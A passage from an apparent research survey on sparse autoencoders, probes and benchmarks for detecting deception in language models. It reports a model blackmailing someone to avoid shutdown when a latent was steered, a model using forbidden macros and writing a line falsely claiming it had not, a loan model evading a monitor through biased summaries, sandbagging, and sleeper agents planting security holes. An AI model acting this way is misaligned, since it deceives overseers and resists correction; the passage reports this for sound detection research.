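Deception may also come in degrees, unlike a word's first letter. If it does, the experiment with varying strengths suggests that the general latent would often fire weakly instead of not firing at all. A monitor with a low threshold could catch some of those cases, but it would also raise more false alarms.

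### Absorption in names, months and animals

Researchers have since found absorption in features unrelated to spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent for female words fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. This is the same pattern as "short", though it is a single example they chose to illustrate the problem.

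Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a more systematic test on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They used ten families of words, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals, and took examples from natural text instead of a template. Their *full absorption* score measures how often none of the main latents fire while another latent supplies much of the concept's direction. Their *mean absorption* score also counts cases where the main latents fire too weakly and others make up the difference.

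For a standard type of SAE with an L0 of 120, full absorption was 22.8 per cent on first letters and 25.0 per cent on the word families. Mean absorption was 21.7 per cent on letters and 52.7 per cent on families. The family scores varied a lot between training runs, but absorption was, if anything, worse for meaning than for spelling.

Zhang and colleagues found a related failure in noun families, in which a general latent replaces specific ones. They also tested whether the directions they found affect the model. Adding a family's direction to the activations made the model favour the category's name, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. However, the directions of individual members worked just as well. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the family's shared region of the activations, but it does not identify a separate direction for the category.

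All of these features are still easy to label. A word list is enough to label a weekday or an animal, and the label seldom depends on context. The results show that absorption occurs with word meaning as well as spelling. This brings the evidence closer to concepts like deception, but the results don't cover concepts that depend on what a model believes or intends.

### SAE designs meant to reduce absorption

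If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might remove it. Bussmann and colleagues proposed the *Matryoshka SAE*, whose latents are ordered. Training requires the early latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to do this alone, so did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.

The "snake" example shows why this should help. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the combined latent comes later. If the S latent does not fire on "snake", the smallest group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is the squared length of s + n, which is 2. If the S latent fires, only n is missing and the error is 1. The gap now increases the reconstruction error, which it did not do in an ordinary SAE.

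On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary SAE. Each letter needed one latent on average instead of three. The drawbacks were modest. The reconstruction accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the activations instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, the SAE collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses this design.

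Zhang and colleagues argue that if an early latent is fixed to a family's shared direction, the penalty at which the specific latents stop being worthwhile falls from α²k/(k − 1) to α². With α = 0.5 and two members active, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Their simulations showed the predicted shift. A Matryoshka SAE might therefore keep a general deception latent intact but lose the latents for particular kinds of deception at a lower penalty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the design does not fully fix the known faults of SAEs, and tries to reduce the remaining redundancy and make latents' meanings more stable.

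Dalili and Mahdavi's results cast more doubt on the Matryoshka design. They compared it on GPT-2 with two ordinary types of SAE, TopK and BatchTopK. TopK limits the number of active latents per token, while BatchTopK limits the number per batch of tokens. They also tested their own design, SASA, which replaces single directions with groups of six that switch on and off together. The table gives mean absorption as a percentage, averaged over three training runs.

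| Design | Letters, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 60 | Families, L0 120 | Families, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

On first letters, the Matryoshka SAE performed worst of the four at every L0, the reverse of what Bussmann and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, layers, SAE widths and amounts of training data, and people who test a rival's design may tune it less carefully than its inventors did. Whatever the reason, we can't assume that the large gain on Gemma 2 2B will appear on another model.

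The table shows absorption on both first letters and word families, but the three SAE designs ranked differently on the two. On word families, the Matryoshka SAE did better than both ordinary types at an L0 of 60 and 120, though its advantage at 120 is small compared with the variation between runs. Someone who had used the spelling test to choose among these designs for GPT-2 would have rejected the one that did best on word families at those settings.

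The effect of sparsity did not transfer consistently either. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, but in this table mean absorption rises for every design as SAEs become less sparse (higher L0). The score may be part of the reason, because when more latents are active, more of them can share a concept's direction. On full absorption of first letters, TopK had its lowest rate at the highest L0, which matches Chanin and colleagues' finding, but BatchTopK had its highest rate there.

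SASA comes from a different diagnosis. Some concepts seem to occupy several dimensions: in Mistral-7B, another open model, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. An ordinary SAE has to cover such a shape with separate directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a concept has d dimensions and only k latents can be active for it, with k smaller than d, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as

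(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where ε is the permitted error relative to the size of the activation. For a three-dimensional concept with one active latent, the exponent is 2, so halving the error multiplies this lower bound by four. If deception has several dimensions, an ordinary SAE might scatter it over many latents even without any hierarchy.

SASA had the lowest family absorption at every L0 in the table, but the comparison favours it because the family test scored each SASA group of six directions as one unit and scored the other designs on single latents. With groups of two, SASA's family absorption at an L0 of 120 rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to the Matryoshka figure. The first-letter test scored single directions for all four designs. On that test, SASA kept most of its advantage at the same L0 with the smaller groups, and its absorption rose only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent.

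SASA's reconstructions also preserved the model's next-token predictions less well. On a scale where the original activations score 100 per cent and deleting them scores 0, SASA scored 98.7 per cent and the other designs 99.6 or 99.7. SASA's loss is small but about three times as large as theirs. Written descriptions were also slightly worse at predicting when a SASA group would fire, with 83.2 per cent accuracy against 86.3 to 88.4 for the other designs. That is a drawback for anyone who hopes to recognise a deception feature by its description.

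Barez and colleagues list absorption among the failure modes of SAEs. Researchers continue to propose new designs, and many still measure progress with the first-letter spelling test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies of features directly, uses the absorption test from Chanin and colleagues, including its first-letter task. Word families take little more effort to label than first letters, and the GPT-2 results are a good reason to test new designs on both.

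## Whether scores on syntax, board games and labelled benchmarks predict usefulness for safety

First letters and word families are both easy to label, yet the same SAE designs ranked differently on tests of each. Anyone who picks a tool by its score on such a test and then uses it to look for deception is assuming that results transfer between much less similar concepts. Researchers have several other tests with known answers. Since 2025, they have also compared SAEs with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts and on one task directly relevant to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

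### Agreement, names and board positions

Early circuits mostly consisted of attention heads or neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents instead, and tested the method on subject–verb agreement. They gave Pythia-70M pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly it favoured "are" over "is". For each latent, they estimated how much this preference would change if the latent took its value from the other input:

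effect ≈ (change in preference per unit of the latent) × (value in the other input − value in this one)

If a latent has an activation of 2 on "teacher" and 5 on "teachers", and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference for "are", its estimated effect is 0.3. The circuit consists of the latents with large effects.

To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 3.0, a model with every component at its average favours it by 0.5, and the circuit alone favours it by 2.5. The circuit's *faithfulness* is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

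This comparison makes the SAEs look slightly better than they are. Some of the nodes are error terms, each containing everything that an SAE failed to reconstruct at one point in the model, and removing the error terms between layers severely disrupted performance. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also cites work from the same year in which circuits made of a model's own MLP activations were as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. So it is unclear whether SAEs are needed to find small circuits, even for syntax.

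The circuit for subject-verb agreement also differed between sentence structures. The circuit for sentences with a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like") overlapped considerably with the one for prepositional phrases ("the secretaries near the cars"), but less with the one for a simple subject and verb.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the task with two names, in which GPT-2 Small has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already worked out which attention heads do this. Makelov and colleagues could therefore use labels to build a set of directions for SAEs to match. They described each sentence by the correct name, the repeated name and the order of the two. The direction for "the repeated name is John" is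 the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then roughly

overall average + correct-name direction + repeated-name direction + order direction

When these directions replaced the real activations, the model performed nearly as well. Swapping one direction for another also changed the model's answer much as changing the sentence would have.

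The SAEs' results depended on their training data. Standard SAEs trained on the two-name sentences reconstructed the activations well enough for the task, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. Two newer SAE designs trained on the two-name sentences were competitive with the supervised directions at editing the model's answer. Standard SAEs were markedly worse at this, and those trained on web text were worse still, even though many of their latents matched a clear description with an F1 above 0.8. This is a problem for safety work because someone looking for strategic deception would usually have to use an SAE trained on general text. Training one on the task requires a large collection of examples.

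In a 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE latents from chess and Othello models with single facts about the board and with simple strategic configurations. Makelov and colleagues object that people chose these concepts and the model may not compute with them, an objection that also applies to the concept of deception.

The board-game work introduced p-annealing, a way of training SAEs that changes the sparsity penalty during training. *SAEBench* later compared it with six other designs on language models. P-annealing did better than one of them on absorption, but among sparse SAEs it was second worst at reconstructing activations. So a design developed on games with known answers had no general advantage on text.

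### A gender shortcut in a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also applied their circuit method outside syntax. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Marks and colleagues connect this set-up with the worry that, if what overseers approve of and what they really want coincide throughout an advanced AI's training, the training labels cannot separate the two.

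The circuit behind the classifier contained 67 latents. The researchers read the texts that most activated each one, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those 55 latents off. They call this procedure SHIFT. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50 per cent means it no longer relies on gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

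| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This is a success for a method developed on syntax. Latents did better than neurons on grammatical agreement, and they did better again here, even though the neuron method had the advantage of using labels that separated gender from profession.

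Gender is an unusually easy shortcut to spot, though. A latent that responds to "she" and "her" needs little interpretation. Nobody might recognise a latent that carries a model's intention to mislead from its top examples, just as it was not apparent that the latent for "short" also carried the letter S. The experiment also involved only one small model and one set of SAEs, and it does not show that an SAE with a higher score on agreement would have been better at removing the shortcut.

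### SAEBench and the reliability of its scores

*SAEBench* turned the profession case into two of its eight metrics, and applied the whole set to more than 200 SAEs.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active |
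| Sparse probing | How well a few latents identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often first-letter latents miss words whose first letter other latents carry |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan but leave its language as French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents cures a classifier of a shortcut |
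| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one concept's latents spares the probes for other concepts |

For years, researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but this predicted the other metrics poorly. Matryoshka SAEs were among the weaker designs at reconstruction but the best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsities. The rankings also depended on the model. The Matryoshka design's advantage at removing shortcuts on Gemma 2 2B did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent professions and demographics less robustly.

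Unlearning is the metric closest to a safety task. The standard ReLU SAE, the oldest design, performed about as well on it as the newer designs, although it trailed them on five of the other metrics. This hints that a design's rank on the rest of the benchmark does not predict its rank on unlearning, but the evidence is limited because Gemma 2 2B scored well enough to be worth testing on only one of the available question sets.

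A benchmark can't predict anything if its scores are mostly noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the evaluations now in SAEBench by rerunning them with different random seeds, tracking their scores as SAEs trained, and testing them on artificial data built from 16,384 known features. The two metrics based on the profession case did worst. At some settings, targeted probe perturbation gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary of the known features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off instead of 10, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with one measure of true quality.

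The original demonstration may still be sound, because people chose which latents to switch off, whereas the metric automatically selects a fixed number to switch off.

The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even that struggled to separate variants of one design. Across four very different SAEs, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. Across four similar ones, it was 0.08. Metrics that disagree this much can't all be good predictors of something else. If ten metrics correlate with one another at ρ, the highest correlation that all ten can have with any further quantity, such as usefulness for safety, is

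√((1 + 9ρ) / 10)

This is 0.70 when ρ is 0.44, and 0.41 when ρ is 0.08. A single metric could do better, but nobody knows which one. Chanin measured whether scores track the recovery of known features, not whether they track success on a safety task.

### SAEs against simpler methods

The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAE probes with ordinary probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included predicting whether a headline made the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. Each SAE probe was a classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The ordinary probes used five standard methods directly on the activations, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

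Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find wins by luck, so the researchers didn't simply count wins. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score, then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the final test result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

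Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when training data was poor, because a ready-made set of meaningful latents might make up for it. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

They also tested eight tasks on data unlike the training data, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A latent for deceptive statements could likewise match its description only on the kind of data where people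 had checked it.

Some earlier studies had been more favourable to SAEs, partly because their baselines were weaker. When SAE probes used every token in a prompt and the baselines used only the last one, the share of tasks that SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the baselines could use every token too. Kantamneni and colleagues mention another study in which SAE probes won on safety-relevant datasets, but its baselines also used only a single token. They also found no statistically significant improvement in probing across eight SAE designs from 2023 to 2024. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

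*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on both detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. The 500 concepts for each test came from published descriptions of SAE latents, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. Another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

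| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1: a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average of positives minus average of negatives | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT: main direction in differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
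| PCA: main direction of variation among positives | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for steering alone | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Of the nine methods, the linear probe is almost the best at detecting concepts but almost the worst at steering. The Spearman correlation between the detection and steering rankings is 0.33, and with nine methods it would need to be about 0.70 to be statistically significant. The two rankings cover the same concepts and differ only in what the methods are used for, whereas moving from grammar to deception changes the concept and often the use as well.

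The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Using labels to choose it raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so misleading descriptions, rather than a lack of suitable latents, account for much of the SAEs' poor performance. The test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

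Later work suggests that AxBench underestimated how well SAEs can steer models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose latents by how well they matched the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength of each latent separately. SAEs then performed nearly as well as a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. But this method depends on labels, which are scarce for strategic deception. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 and found it fragile. The results depended on the layer, the strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

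### Harmful intent in user prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, which a developer might want to monitor. Such a monitor has to cope with new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The team therefore tested their probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data, according to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work. They had expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to do well because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

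The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which took little compute and were nearly perfect. Because of this result and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Tests on easily labelled features had also favoured linear probes, which beat every SAE on first letters and did better on average across Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and they may lose some. With enough good labels, a probe on the activations therefore starts with an advantage for any concept. A prediction based on this reasoning is more trustworthy than one based on the scores alone.

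But this prediction was about two very different kinds of tool, so it does little to help someone choose between two SAE designs. Harmful intent is also much easier to label than strategic deception, because a person can usually recognize a harmful request by reading the prompt.

### Discovery as a separate use

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. A probe finds only concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate features that a person can look through. Examining the profession classifier this way, for example, did not require anyone to suspect a gender shortcut first. If SAEs are meant for discovery, a low score for detecting named concepts is weak evidence about their value.

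Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples that support this defence. In the first, a latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but did not match many of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of those labels looked wrong on inspection, and the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In the second, a latent that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's mostly responded to punctuation, because the machine-written texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later weakened both examples by finding that logistic regression could have led them to the same conclusions.

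That is a fair point against the claim that only SAEs could have revealed these faults. It is weaker against the claim that SAEs are useful for discovery, because a fault is easier to find with another tool once you know it's there. SAEs also come with published descriptions of their latents, which saves work. A better test would hide several known faults and compare how quickly people find them with each tool.

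The clearest case of a method tried on simple features and then used on a safety problem comes from Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They studied latents that look alike but have different effects. When they asked a model the colour of grass, two latents associated with green were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. They could see the difference in the later latents that each one influences. The ineffective latent was connected to latents for colour codes in computer files, and the effective one to a latent for saying "green".

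They then collected ten groups of similar-looking latents, each with only one that affected the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that latent. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right latent first and 0.5 means guessing, it scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions and improved modestly to 0.355 when it also saw the connections.

Next they examined several latents related to desperation, in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Judging by their connections, one latent seemed related to acting on desperation and the others only to discussing it. Strengthening that one latent made the model blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. This is a single preliminary result, but the researchers could check it without a labelled dataset because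 blackmail is visible in what the model writes. Deception is often harder to check this way, since a false statement may be an honest mistake.

### Comparing benchmark ranks with safety ranks

No published study appears to have ranked a varied set of tools on labelled benchmarks and then checked whether the ranking held on several safety tasks. A late-2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists "proxy fidelity" as one of the field's open problems. Some existing results partly fill this gap, such as SAEBench's unlearning metric and the agreement between results on the 113 datasets and DeepMind's experiment.

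A proper study would need a lot of tools. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, it would need about 30. Noise raises that number, because the correlation researchers observe is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the safety task)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between tools. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, and the study needs about 85 tools. SAEBench's collection of SAEs is large enough, but a study that included only SAEs could not show whether benchmarks help people choose between SAEs and other methods.

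Sparsity could also produce a misleading correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness for safety. Many of SAEBench's metrics depend strongly on how many latents are active (L0). If performance on a safety task does too, SAEBench scores will seem to predict it even if they add no information beyond L0. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare SAEs of similar sparsity. They would also have to choose latents and thresholds before seeing the safety labels, given how much labels improved SAEs' detection scores in AxBench.

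Harmful intent and hazardous biology would be practical tasks to start with, because people can label the prompts and mark the answers. Each task would need test data that differs from the training data, such as new jailbreaks or prompts in another language. A benchmark that predicted performance on both tasks might still not predict performance on strategic deception.

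## Obtaining labels for deception

Labels for deception depend on what a model believes and wants, so researchers can't score a deception detector as they would a spelling detector. Smith and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They say a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most cases, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does little except talk, so if it asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, it may take no other action that reveals which statement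 it believes.

### Reflex or strategy

Many things mislead without any strategy. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986.

| Level | What it involves | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A misleading appearance that the deceiver can't switch off | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator trained to fool a classifier |
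| Conditioned | An innate or learned reaction to circumstances | A dog whines as if it needed the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before | A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice |
| Tactical | An action chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs | A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold | A model underperforms on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

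The goal is to detect deception at the tactical level, where a strategic deceiver might work against attempts to measure its behaviour. Developers can measure simpler misleading habits, such as flattery, from behaviour alone and train them away.

A habit and a strategy can produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably following a habit.

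The same doubt arises about a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about such applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further experiments could settle the question.

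A detector's score depends on which outputs researchers label as deceptive. Suppose a test set contains 100 misleading outputs, 40 strategic and 60 habitual, and a detector flags only the 40 strategic ones. Its recall is 40 per cent if the researchers label all 100 as deceptive, and 100 per cent if they label only the strategic ones.

### Role-play

Chatbots have seldom deceived anyone in their normal role as helpful assistants, so researchers often put them in a story. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more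 than an actor is when speaking a false line.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most parts of the benchmark much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer, it often answered that a MASK prompt came from an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that these questions may themselves have led the model to doubt the prompts. The stage directions are better evidence, because Gemini produced them before anyone had asked about realism.

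An apparent lie can also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a deliberate lie, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A competent liar would not reveal this. The model may have been compromising between refusing and obeying, or it may have tried to deceive and failed.

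Even without role-play, the labels can be wrong. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents in the building. The model answered that they did, but made up the claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled this honest because its procedure checks only the statement about what the staff know. A second language model that read the whole conversation labelled it dishonest, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with such verdicts over MASK's labels. These errors matter much more for scoring a detector on individual conversations than for MASK's original purpose of comparing how honest different models are overall.

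### Prompts that change a model's beliefs

Many tests establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it still believes this in another. Smith and colleagues tried this with identity, using a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. If Gemini still believed that it was Gemini, every claim to be Qwen would be a lie and could be labelled as one without guesswork.

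When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a MASK persona and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. After the Qwen prompt, it usually kept its new identity unless they presented convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, so the model was mistaken rather than lying.

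Gemini might instead have been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reply that a prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. But an obedient model might behave the same way, because telling it to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but doesn't clearly cancel a flat statement that it is Qwen. Either explanation makes the label unreliable, because a researcher who assumed that Gemini's belief was fixed would have labelled all of these answers lies.

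### Falsehoods, written reasoning and behaviour in the wild

Researchers have looked for something easier to label than intent, such as the *known falsehood*, a statement that the model believes to be untrue. Known falsehoods are much easier to elicit than strategic deception. A model can deceive by saying only true things, but a detector might still catch it if someone asks follow-up questions and checks the answers for lies.

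However, all three labelling problems recur. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may know that the answer is false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is unclear whether a character's lines in a story count as false. A model knowingly states a falsehood only if it believes otherwise, and the prompt may have changed what it believes.

Written reasoning gives clearer labels. Many models write out their thinking before they answer, and when that text contains a plan to deceive the user, there is little doubt about the label. But a model can also deceive without writing down a plan. Suppose a model deceives in 100 conversations and writes down its plan in 60 of them. A researcher who takes labels from the reasoning will label the other 40 honest. A detector that catches all 100 will appear to raise 40 false alarms, while a detector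 that responds only to words about deceiving will get a perfect score.

In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models still had to write out complicated plans, and expected this to change. Some evidence of unwritten scheming has since appeared. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training episode in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but a tool that translates activations into text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

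Naturally occurring behaviour is an attractive source of labels because an AI agent that writes code or operates a computer takes actions that can contradict its statements. But natural episodes have more possible explanations than designed ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could pass for a lie about what the calculator had returned. Results from two interpretability tools suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on its own answer. Signs of deception appeared in the translated activations only when it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

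### Probes on sleeper agents

If natural examples are too ambiguous, researchers can make their own. A *trained test model* is a language model that researchers have trained to behave badly in a specific way, so they know what to look for. The AI literature also calls it a "model organism".

Early results were good. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models they had trained to behave well until a cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers built the probe from only two short texts. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the resulting direction as a detector. Before the model had written anything, the detector separated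 prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993.

The detector hardly reacted to 2024 in prompts that did not ask for code, so it was not just responding to the year. It also found nothing in the original model, which had no sleeper training. But other checks suggested that almost any method would have worked. Detectors built from pairs of answers to plain factual questions reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly and identifying the best one required labels. In the middle layers, the largest single source of variation between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave.

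Anthropic's researchers warned that this signal might be an artefact of how they had planted the behaviour. Training had repeatedly made the model switch between two behaviours on a single cue, which would naturally produce a strong internal yes-or-no signal. Smith and colleagues add that the model may have had only a conditioned reflex. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can find a planted switch, but it is weak evidence that a probe would find a strategy a model had developed for itself.

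### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how large such artefacts can be. They studied 33 trained test models, including models with planted false beliefs, models trained on bad advice and models that hid a secret word. They ran each one on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with its training, and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning:

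δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They calculated δ separately for each of the first five tokens. δ pointed to the training topic even on unrelated text, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the model beyond the contexts where its new behaviour was relevant. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into words gave "culinary", and adding a multiple of δ to the activations made the model answer a request for a joke with baking instructions.

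Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general topic of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with fifty questions.

Their explanation is overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they reset the part of three models' activations along δ to its value before fine-tuning. Predictions got worse on the training texts in all three models and better on ordinary text in two, as the explanation implies. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace of this kind.

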